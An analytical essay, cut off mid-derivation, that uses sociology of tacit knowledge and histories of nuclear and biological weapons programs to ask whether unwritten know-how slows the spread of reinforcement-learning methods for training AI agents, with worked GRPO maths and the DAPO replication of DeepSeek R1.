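# Tacit knowledge and the spread of methods for training AI agents

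## What is tacit knowledge, and how is a language-model agent trained?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot. People acquire it mainly through practice and through contact with someone who already has the skill. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. Sociologists of science used it to explain why a competent laboratory may fail to repeat another's work even with the right papers. The idea then entered arguments about weapons. If part of the skill of building a nuclear or biological weapon is never written down, a newcomer who has only the papers will get stuck, at least for a while.

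A similar argument may apply to AI agents. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and its behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers can train agents by reinforcement learning, in which they let the model try tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the parameters so that the better attempts become more likely. Anyone can read how this works, but reading may not be enough, because the people who do it may also rely on a feel for when a training run is going wrong, which tasks are worth building, and which ways of scoring will encourage the wrong behavior. If that feel is hard to acquire, it could delay someone who wants to train a dangerous autonomous agent. Governments might count on that delay, which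 would be a mistake if the feel is easy to acquire.

### Tacit, explicit and secret knowledge

In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand but cannot say how they do it. A witness can produce a likeness with the police Identikit, a set of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, but only by matching each drawing against the whole face they remember, and they cannot put that matching into words. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that Polanyi drew no sharp line between tacit and explicit knowledge, since a reader needs tacit knowledge to understand and apply anything explicit. Whether a set of instructions is complete therefore depends on the reader, and the same manual may be enough for an engineer with ten years in the field but useless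 to a student.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) defines explicit and tacit knowledge in a way that is more workable for studying weapons programs. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can formulate in words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and pass on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", and people cannot pass it on effectively by impersonal means alone. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) adopts both definitions and gives the example of Iranian engineers who had plenty of information about centrifuges but lost a number of machines before they discovered that the assembly workers needed gloves.

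The definition of tacit knowledge covers both knowledge that no one has yet written down and knowledge that perhaps cannot be written down. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the British sociologist Harry Collins (2010) separates these cases by sorting tacit knowledge into three types. Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken only because of how people relate to one another, for instance when an expert does not realize what a novice needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the understanding that gets a cyclist through traffic.

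In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins says that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge, but that nobody can yet foresee a way to spell out the collective type. He adds that the three usually occur together and feel the same to a person who lacks them. A novice who fails therefore cannot tell from the failure whether a better manual would have helped. Somatic knowledge can hardly matter much in training language models, where people mostly read charts and edit code. Most of the candidates for tacit knowledge in this work look relational. If they are, a sufficiently patient author could write them down, a piece at a time.

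Collins also classifies deliberate secrets as relational tacit knowledge, because an outsider needs contact with an insider to learn them. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) observes that, on this account, a secret is tacit only relative to particular circumstances and relationships. For a question about delay, it is better to treat secrets separately. Secret knowledge is knowledge that someone could write down, or has written down, and withholds. A single leaked file or a competitor's decision to publish can reveal a secret to everyone at once, but a leaked file does not spread tacit knowledge, because the file never contained it. For example, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) that a company used for its last model may be a secret, while its engineers' sense of which unusual fluctuations in a chart they can ignore is tacit, at least until one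 of them manages to explain it.

### How know-how fails to pass between laboratories

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins followed physicists trying to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality factor, or Q, of a sapphire crystal, which describes how slowly the crystal's vibrations die away. A group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. Laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million. The Russians had published work on the method, including a book. The missing knowledge began to emerge when members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and when a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov worked in Glasgow for about a week that year and another the next.

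Collins distinguishes five reasons why knowledge may fail to pass between laboratories until people visit each other:

1. *Concealed knowledge.* The expert keeps back the tricks of the trade, or the journal has no room for them. Checkhov made his exploratory runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved a pumping time of two and a half hours, and a published report would be unlikely to mention it.
2. *Mismatched salience.* Expert and novice attend to different variables, so the expert does not think to tell and the novice does not know to ask. Checkhov hung the crystal on a very short thread, where the Glasgow group had used long ones. A diagram in the Russian book did show a short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing.
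3. *Ostensive knowledge.* Pointing, showing or touching conveys what words and pictures cannot. The thread needed grease, and there is no vocabulary for exactly how much.
4. *Unrecognized knowledge.* The expert does something that matters without realizing it, and the visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. Collins places the choice of thread partly here (silk in Moscow, steel piano wire in Glasgow), because its importance emerged only as the two groups worked together.
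5. *Uncognized knowledge.* People have the ability without knowing how they do it, as when they form acceptable sentences in their native language. Collins found no instance in the sapphire case, since both groups already shared the language of science.

The categories overlap. Collins allows that the vacuum and the thread length could each count as concealment or as mismatched salience, and the grease spreads over several headings. (One method was to draw the thread behind an experimenter's ear. Some people's skin turned out to be too dry, and the laboratory notebook duly records a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".)

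Collins claims only that the missing know-how caused at least some of the twenty-year delay. Western physicists also wondered whether the Russian crystals were special, and Soviet and Western scientists had little contact during the Cold War. Once the two groups met, roughly three weeks of shared laboratory work, spread over a year, led to a Glasgow reading above 100 million. An Australian group also briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, with a tungsten wire, so a visit was not the only way to replicate the result.

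The Glasgow physicists learned, in part, to be more patient. They used to accept a value after a morning of runs that agreed, whereas Checkhov would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days. Collins concludes that it helps to know how hard a result is to get, and proposes that papers report how many attempts it took. It helps even more to know that the result is possible. A physicist told him that starting a helium-neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew that it did. In AI, imitators can learn from a published test score that a result is possible before they try to reproduce it.

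Collins describes four ways in which difficult procedures become routine over time. Contact between people makes obscure parts of the procedure obvious. Better science shows experts what they had been doing all along. The unspoken skill may spread until most people in the field have it. Or somebody packages the procedure in a "turnkey" form that replaces the skill. People codify know-how when they turn it into instructions, default settings or software for others to use. They have black-boxed it when the result works for users who do not understand what goes on inside. Packaging is an obvious route for a skill that people exercise almost entirely through software.

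### One step of training

Training starts from an existing language model, either the developer's own or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) used small models from the open-weight Qwen family, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One of their settings used programming tasks, including bug fixes, from real software projects such as pandas, a library for handling tables of data.

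The model receives a description of the bug and writes an action, such as a command to open a file. The environment runs the command and returns the text a programmer would see on the screen. (An environment consists of the tasks, the tools, the simulated workspace and the check that scores the result.) The model then writes its next action with the history in view, and this repeats until it finishes or reaches a step limit. The record of one attempt, from first prompt to final outcome, is called a rollout. At the end, a verifier, which may be an ordinary program or another model, determines whether the attempt succeeded. For a bug fix, the verifier can run the project's tests and return 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

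Wang and Ammanabrolu formalize this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the model never sees the environment's full state. Each action aₜ changes the state and produces a text observation and a reward rₜ. Training aims to maximize the expected value of the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps, where the factor γ can give later rewards less weight. Often every reward except the last is zero, so when the model succeeds after forty commands, the rewards don't show which commands contributed to the success.

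An algorithm has to turn these scores into changes to the model. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Wang and Ammanabrolu credit to Shao and colleagues (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group. The comparison gives every attempt a number, its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

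Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and succeeds in two. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each success then scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the text the model wrote in the two successful attempts somewhat more probable, and the text it wrote in the six failures somewhat less probable, in proportion to these scores. It skips text that came from the environment, and it normally limits how much changing a probability can improve the training objective in one update.

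More generally, if a fraction p of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1−p)). Rare successes therefore count heavily, and a single success in eight has an advantage of +2.65. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If a model succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts at a task, only about 8 percent of its groups of eight will contain a success, and the computation spent on the other groups is wasted. At a success rate of 50 percent, nearly every group contains both successes and failures. So as the model improves, someone has to keep finding tasks that it solves sometimes but not always.

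Even this short formula leaves choices open. Statistical software often divides by one less than the number of attempts when it computes a standard deviation, which changes the two scores in the worked example to +1.62 and −0.54. This difference has the same effect as a slightly smaller learning rate and does little harm. But a reader who rebuilds the software from a paper makes many such choices, and some may do more harm.

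A recipe is a published account of how someone trained a model. A full recipe identifies the starting model and any worked examples the developers first fine-tuned it on. It describes the tasks, the environments, the verifier and the rewards, as well as the algorithm and its settings, such as the learning rate, the group size, the limit on steps and the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words. It also covers the infrastructure, which is the machines and programs that generate rollouts and update the model. Much of the programming comes from frameworks, which are open-source software with built-in algorithms and default settings. Wang and Ammanabrolu, for example, extended a framework called veRL.

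Settings can decide whether training works. On the programming tasks, when Wang and Ammanabrolu allowed an 8-billion-parameter model ten tool calls and about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), training left its score at 3 percent. With forty calls and 6,000 tokens, training raised the score from 4 to 22 percent. They describe an evaluation set of only 25 programming tasks, so the figures are imprecise, but the difference between no learning and some learning is clear. In a simple text adventure game, they report that steps beyond eight bring negligible benefit. That seems too strong, since success after training rose from 73 percent with eight steps to 88 percent with sixteen. The right limit for the game is also a poor guide to the right limit for programming.

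These numbers are now explicit knowledge that anyone can copy, but a reader can't look up the right number for an environment that nobody has written about. It is similarly unclear how to notice a training collapse (a gradual or sudden loss of performance during a run) before it ruins the work, and how to build a verifier that the model can pass only by doing the task.

### The claim in three premises

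MacKenzie and Spinardi take tacit knowledge to be so important to nuclear weapons that, if design stopped and no new generation learned the craft from the old, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. An argument that missing know-how will slow the spread of dangerous agents needs more than an analogous finding about AI. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, asks both how important tacit knowledge is to the task and how essential it is to proliferation. These questions can have different answers, because a skill may be indispensable and still easy to come by. For agent training there is also the matter of time. Spelled out, the claim has three premises, and it needs all of them:

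1. Success in training a capable agent depends on know-how that documents do not carry. The test is what outsiders achieve when they have a published recipe, adequate computing power and ordinary engineering skill, but no contact with the people who wrote it. If they regularly match the original result, this premise fails.

2. The actors of concern lack this know-how and cannot get it cheaply by another route. They might hire someone who has it, run a framework with the know-how already built in, or work it out by trial and error. They might ask an AI system for help, or download an agent that somebody else has trained. The answer need not be the same for a state with a large budget as for a small criminal group.

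3. The resulting delay is long enough to matter. This depends on the length of the delay and also on what others can do in the meantime. Six months could be valuable to a government that has a safeguard nearly ready, and worth very little if, by the end of them, a freely downloadable model can do what the delayed group was trying to train.

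## What did weapons programs have to learn that documents did not teach?

Nobody can observe tacit knowledge directly, so sociologists infer it from gaps in experts' explanations of their work and from failed attempts to copy something from documents. Both kinds of evidence can mislead. An expert who calls the work an art may be protecting a job, or may never have tried to write it all down. People who failed to make a copy may have lacked a material or a fact that someone was withholding, or may not have wanted an exact copy. The most convincing case would be one where people had full documents and the right materials, wanted the same result as the original, and still failed.

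Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) followed British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a fairly simple and cheap carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. None of them got one working from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with somebody who had already built one. Contact with a middleman who knew about the laser but had never made it work was not enough, and some laboratories failed even with a good contact. But the laboratories were competitors, and some scientists answered direct questions truthfully while volunteering nothing else. So it's not clear how much of the knowledge missing from the papers was tacit and how much was merely secret.

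The two are even harder to separate in weapons programs, because governments keep far more secret and the materials are far more difficult to get.

### What the bomb designers could not write down

The best-known study of tacit knowledge in weapons work is a 1995 article by MacKenzie and Spinardi. MacKenzie reprinted it almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The article draws on the wartime history of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, on interviews with later designers, and on the record of how other countries got the bomb.

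The physicists who set up Los Alamos thought the job would be small once they had the nuclear material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered around 3,000, and many of them worked on engineering problems the physicists had assumed were simple practical matters.

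Underestimating a job doesn't necessarily mean lacking tacit knowledge, though. The physicists also lacked some ordinary facts, such as an unexpected property of reactor-made plutonium that forced them to abandon one of their designs in 1944. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the rest of what the physicists lacked could have been explicit knowledge too, which a metallurgist or an engineer could have looked up. They doubt it, but add that historians of the project had not investigated whether the missing knowledge was tacit or explicit.

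MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews are better evidence. They spoke to nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, both designers and computing specialists, and discussed only unclassified matters. By the late 1980s, the American laboratories had put much of their knowledge into simulation programs, which the designers call codes and which were typically between 100,000 and a million lines long. This makes the interviews especially useful for studying AI training, where people also hope that software can do the skilled work.

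The designers did not think that the codes had taken over weapon design, because every code relied on approximations and even modern ones left out major pieces of physics. One designer estimated that the codes explain 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent. To compensate, the laboratories checked each code against test explosions and adjusted it until it reproduced earlier results. Designers were fairly content if the energy released came within 25 percent of the prediction. Between 10 and 30 percent of American tests were done to investigate the models rather than to try out a weapon. Even so, a code sometimes gave the right answer and nobody knew why.

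The remaining knowledge was what the designers called judgment. Experienced designers have a feel for which parts of a code to trust, and for how a weapon's age, the temperature or small variations in manufacture will affect its performance. One designer tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". Although this is just one person's account of one attempt, it may be the study's most telling detail, because he had the skill, the security clearance and the motive to write down what he knew.

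New designers learned by working next to senior ones, who reviewed their simulation results and test proposals. Interviewees said a newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Dennis also says it takes ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and he writes that the United States had only 50 such people even at the height of the Cold War. That number seems to be a mistake, because MacKenzie and Spinardi's source gave about fifty for the late 1980s and a maximum of eighty, around 1976. Another interviewee counted some seventy in the late 1980s. The group was small by any of these counts, which fits the idea that the skill was hard to acquire, but a country that runs a limited number of tests also has work for only a limited number of designers. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one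 proposal in twenty made it onto the test schedule.

The factories also depended on unwritten skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a source who wrote that "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and that workers in the plants learned to fill the gaps in the specifications. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, someone had to decide whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each weapon system.

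The designers' claims call for some caution, because many of them were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing at the time, and it was convenient for them to say that their judgment needed tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasonably reply that the role of tacit knowledge was not denied by the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban, or by the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

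A more serious problem is that these designers worked on very refined weapons. The military wanted weapons that were small and light for their power, which pushed the designs close to failure. Everyone agreed that this work took experience, but one source said that for larger and simpler weapons, "much of the physics of nuclear weapons is quite forgiving". Ten years is therefore the time it takes to train someone to improve on the best existing weapon, and is a poor guide to how long a newcomer needs to make a crude one. Similarly, a group that wants a dangerous AI agent might not need the best agent in the world.

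### Attempts to copy the bomb

If documents were enough, a country with the documents and the nuclear material should have been able to copy a bomb quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled the dates for each program, and the table below shows them for the five countries that tested both an atomic and a hydrogen bomb. The years in the fourth column are calculated by subtraction.

| Country | Program began | First atomic test | Years taken | Tried to copy an earlier design? | First hydrogen bomb test |
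|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No sign of it | 1968 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No sign of it | 1967 |

Every later nuclear weapons program took longer than the first, including the two that tried to copy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that these countries were to a large extent reinventing the bomb.

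The Soviet designers had a detailed description and a diagram of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union. None of them had worked on the American project. They were already working on their own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for seventy people. Officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. By Khariton's account, the information from Fuchs did little to reduce the experimental work, and his people still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

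The Soviet bomb project is the standard example of documents failing to convey skill, but it doesn't isolate the effect of missing skill. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even if the designers had known everything the Americans knew. Some of the repeated work may also have been checking, since a team working for Stalin from stolen papers had good reasons to verify them. The documents did save effort in one respect, because the Soviet team felt confident enough to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

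More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. American law ended the collaboration in 1946, and the British had left their written records behind, so they wrote a manual from memory. They hoped it would spare them most of the work, but it did not. In 1944 they had planned a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff for both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the program employed over 5,000 people (not counting industrial workers), with more than 1,000 on weapons alone. The Los Alamos veterans could list the bomb's parts very clearly, but they often knew what a part should be like without knowing how to make it.

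Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which is hard to explain with a simple theory of tacit knowledge, because the British had personal contact with the Americans and the Soviets had only documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons for the delay: Britain devoted fewer resources to producing nuclear material, other parts of the government would not release skilled staff, and the British had to redo experiments whose numerical results were already in American files. (Those results were secret knowledge, not tacit.) These explanations are plausible, but anyone who accepts them for Britain has to consider similar ones for the Soviet delay. The British also changed the design, partly because they thought it unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb, which the Americans had been willing to do. It is therefore not quite right to say that they failed to make a copy.

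Dennis relies heavily on the example of Livermore, a weapons laboratory the United States founded in 1952. Livermore staff with the right clearances could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Dennis takes this as evidence that making a weapon was difficult even for competent professionals with equal access to classified information.

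But Livermore had decided not to copy Los Alamos, and it was testing designs that nobody had tried before and that the files did not describe. Its failures are evidence that new designs are risky, but little evidence of whether its staff could have rebuilt an old design from the documents. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every foreign program succeeded with its first test, and they acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of their own view. If the missing skill could come only from practice with real explosions, we would expect some of those first tests to have failed. Evidently much of the learning could happen before the test, in calculations and in experiments on individual parts.

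Pakistan may be the clearest case of a weapons program that needed more than documents, if the reports about it are true. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had tested in 1966. According to press reports that Dennis cites, China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan would then have had both the plans and the material, yet it reportedly still needed several years to master the design. One US official said that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis judges that China's help had minimal effect on Pakistan's speed. However, that judgment rests on accounts from officials and journalists, and nobody can say how long Pakistan would have taken without the help.

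Iraq's nuclear weapons program began in the mid-1970s with ample money. Its engineers collected the open literature and weapons-related computer programs, and bought a good deal of specialized machinery from Western companies. By 1991 Iraq still had no bomb, and one assessment that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote called the lack of skilled personnel the program's Achilles heel. They take this as evidence that machines do not remove the need for skill. That seems right, but Iraq also lacked the nuclear material, partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981. Organization may have been another reason. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of a book on biological weapons, mention research by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who found that Saddam Hussein's demands led frightened scientists to give unrealistic reports of their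 progress.

Nearly all of these comparisons are hard to interpret because every program that MacKenzie and Spinardi examined, apart from Livermore, had to produce its nuclear material as well as design a weapon. They say nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken, and they refuse to draw any conclusion of the form "it takes x months". The successful programs after the American one whose dates are reasonably well known took between four and ten years in total, with South Africa taking eight and India about ten. These totals set a rough ceiling on the delay from missing know-how, which accounted for an unknown part of that time.

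Some evidence suggests that the delay was largest at the beginning. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, and only France was slower, at eight. The interviewees also had more confidence in written knowledge and computer models for the part of the weapon that a hydrogen bomb adds. That part may depend less on tacit knowledge, or these countries may have learned faster because they already had a trained organization.

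Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", not a show stopper. A program without it will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time for diplomatic and economic pressure. This seems like a fair reading of the cases, though Dennis doesn't estimate how long the delay lasts. He also describes ways to make up for the missing knowledge. India and Israel seem to have applied knowledge from their civilian nuclear programs, and Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers one of the specialized techniques.

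### A design on paper

The most direct challenge to the idea that designing a bomb takes rare skill was Livermore's own Nth Country Experiment. The laboratory began it in 1964 to estimate how hard it would be for one more country, the "nth", to design a nuclear weapon. It hired two young physicists with new PhDs and no weapons experience, and replaced one of them with a third, similarly qualified, after he dropped out the next year. Their task was to design an explosive with a "militarily significant yield", using only unclassified information and basic computing and technical support.

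The experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory's own experts apparently judged the design credible, and one of them told the physicists that their weapon was comparable to the Hiroshima bomb. Public physics and good general training seem to have been enough for a basic design, even in the 1960s. The ten years of apprenticeship that a designer is said to need apply to people who refine advanced weapons.

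But the physicists never built anything, so they did not have to obtain nuclear material, cast metal, or run a factory. Most of the practical trouble in the Soviet, British and Chinese programs came after the point where the experiment stopped. The experiment is therefore compatible with the histories, because three beginners could work out what to build and a whole country could still spend years learning how to build it. A PhD in physics is also a long apprenticeship, so the experiment provides little evidence about people without one.

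The remaining disagreement is about crude weapons. Every well-documented program aimed at a reliable arsenal, and a group that would settle for much less might be able to skip most of the work. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that someone who got hold of the nuclear material could make a crude bomb with knowledge and equipment that anyone could get. Teller dismissed the idea. Taylor later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which stressed that such a group would need people with hands-on experience in several fields. No experiment has settled this. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that their research doesn't rule out people who are willing to take short cuts putting together a crude device "reasonably quickly". They add that South Africa did this to some extent.

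### Could the skill die out?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the world could uninvent nuclear weapons if all design and testing stopped for about two generations. Textbooks and diagrams would survive, but the designers' judgment might be lost, and a country that wanted the bomb again would then have to repeat something like the original invention.

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify the claim in several ways. Future designers would know that a bomb is possible. Many people in France thought a bomb was too ambitious for any country but a superpower until Britain tested one in 1952. Future designers could also learn related skills from the nuclear power industry and from work on conventional explosives, and they might find a simpler route. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore think the loss of skill would have to be combined with control over nuclear materials and changes in what governments want.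 Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes this broader view further and describes "unmaking" a whole weapons complex, with its materials, skills, institutions and meanings. The erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of that process.

Brian Martin, who reviewed the book, objects that MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed dozens of weapons experts but apparently nobody from the peace movement. They present it as conventional wisdom that nobody can uninvent the bomb, and Martin replies that this was never the conventional wisdom among the people who had campaigned for decades to get rid of it. His objection doesn't affect the evidence about designers, but it does suggest that MacKenzie and Spinardi consulted a rather narrow group about what would make disarmament last.

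Some of the skill might fade even if governments keep their weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected that, without test explosions, the laboratories would have to rely much more on computer simulation. They saw this mostly as a loss, and many of the designers they spoke to dreaded it. One could equally describe it as the same community learning to do its job differently.

The skill was also partly collective. Colleagues extensively reviewed every American design before it went into production, and the more than twenty people who returned to Britain from several divisions of Los Alamos still left gaps that none of them could fill. If knowledge is spread out like this, a new program that hires one expert gets only that person's part of it and still has to work out how the parts fit together. For the same reason, an established program can survive losing any one person.

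### Biological weapons

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biological weapons do not spread easily, even though their materials are much easier to obtain than plutonium. She compares the American and Soviet programs with the smaller covert ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Eden and colleagues summarize her argument in their reviews. Nuclear materials behave in physically predictable ways, whereas living organisms evolve and react to how people handle them, so working with them takes more skill. But she focuses mainly on organization: whether people work together long enough to learn from each other, whether they can talk openly, and whether managers combine the separate pieces of work.

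According to Eden's summary, rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy in the Soviet weapons program led people to concentrate on following the "correct" procedures, and some even faked results. The American program was less tyrannical, but it had low priority, poor coordination and several reorganizations, and achieved little. Both countries also had long delays and repeated failures when they tried to move work from one facility or team to another.

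The Soviet program was badly run, but it did not fail. Eden writes that it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and large amounts of other agents. That figure comes from a newspaper report about a Soviet defector, so it deserves some caution. If it is even roughly right, enough money and time allowed the program to reach a very large scale despite poor management, which looks a lot like Dennis's verdict on nuclear weapons.

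Aum Shinrikyo, the group that carried out the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, also tried to make biological weapons, without the resources of a state. According to Philip Egert's review, the group lost some of the tacit knowledge it had built up when it moved this work from Tokyo to a site near Mount Fuji for security reasons, and failures followed. But moving a secret laboratory disrupts many other things too, so it's hard to know how much of the failure was due to lost knowledge.

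Egert also gives an example from legitimate research. Scientists who studied a modified bird flu virus spent ten years preparing the experiment and four years carrying it out, then published the result in an eight-page article. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses this to argue that nobody could repeat the work just by reading the article. Eight pages can't contain everything the team learned in fourteen years, but the time a first team needs is a poor guide to the time a second one needs, since the first team also spent years on approaches that the second can skip. To find out how much the article leaves out, somebody would have to give it to a competent outside group and see whether they could repeat the work, which nobody should do with a dangerous virus.

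Egert says that no example from legitimate research or a weapons program shows that a single rogue microbiologist could carry out a devastating attack. Eden, who admires the book just as much, is less sure that the past will be a good guide. She points to CRISPR-Cas9, a method of editing DNA that appeared while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing her manuscript and made one difficult laboratory skill far easier. Eden asks whether the book's argument will still hold for such tools.

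## Which parts of keeping training stable are hard to learn from a paper?

AI researchers can test a published training method by following it and checking whether they get the published score. This is safe, unlike asking an outside laboratory to test an article about a dangerous virus. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, tried this with the work of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and at first scored well below the published result.

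DeepSeek published an account of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, with GRPO as the training algorithm. It reported 47 percent on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, for a version that started from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B. Yu and colleagues, a team from ByteDance and several universities, applied plain GRPO to the same starting model and got 30 percent. By 17 March 2025 they had reached 50 percent, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They credit four techniques, which they added in five steps because one of the techniques has two versions:

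| Version (each row adds one change) | AIME 2024 score | Problem that the change addresses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported result | 47 | |
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore attempts that hit the length limit | 36 | Sound reasoning lost reward for running out of space |
| Let probabilities rise further in one update | 38 | The model's attempts became too similar |
| Penalize length gradually near the limit | 41 | The model had no warning before the cut-off |
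| Give every token equal weight | 42 | Tokens in long attempts counted for less |
| Replace tasks with all-right or all-wrong groups | 50 | Such groups teach the model nothing |

The second change was small but decisive. GRPO inherits a limit from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm. The usual setting stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the increase exceeds 20 percent in one round of updates. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the limit, because a 20 percent increase would take it to 1.08, but a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Common choices can therefore become almost certain while rare ones barely rise, and after a while the model's attempts at a problem come out nearly identical. This loss of diversity shows up as a fall in entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are. Yu and colleagues raised the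 upper limit to 28 percent, which lifts the rare token's ceiling to 0.0128. The 20 percent setting had been public for almost eight years before this remedy appeared, about two months after DeepSeek's paper drew many teams to the problem.

Weighting all tokens equally is just as easy to describe. Plain GRPO averages over the tokens within each attempt before it averages over attempts, so a token in an attempt of 10,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as one in an attempt of 1,000. As a result, long stretches of gibberish are hardly penalized. Equal weighting added only one point to the score, but Yu and colleagues kept it because it made training steadier.

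The 17-point difference between 30 and 47 is probably the clearest gap anyone has measured between a published recipe and its result, since both runs started from the same model. But it doesn't measure tacit knowledge. Part of the gap may come from the data, because Yu and colleagues used their own set of 17,000 problems. They also suspect that DeepSeek left out critical details, which would make the missing knowledge secret rather than tacit. Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek used similar techniques or reached 47 in some other way.

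Reinforcement learning was notorious for this sort of trouble before language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and found that two groups of five runs could look as if they came from different algorithms. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of PPO's advantage over its predecessor to details that appeared only in code or as side remarks.

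### Two programs that disagree about one model

Most frameworks train a model with two programs. An inference engine generates the rollouts quickly, and a training engine computes the updates. Both load the same parameters and should assign the same probability to every token, but their probabilities differ slightly. Computers round numbers at each step, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions, and the two engines use different orders for speed. The update rule assumes that the rollouts were sampled from the training engine's probabilities, and this training-inference mismatch makes the assumption slightly false.

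A tiny disagreement can grow large over a long rollout. Let δₜ be the logarithm of the training engine's probability for token t, minus the logarithm of the inference engine's probability for it. Then for a rollout of T tokens,

P(rollout, training engine) ÷ P(rollout, inference engine) = exp(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T)

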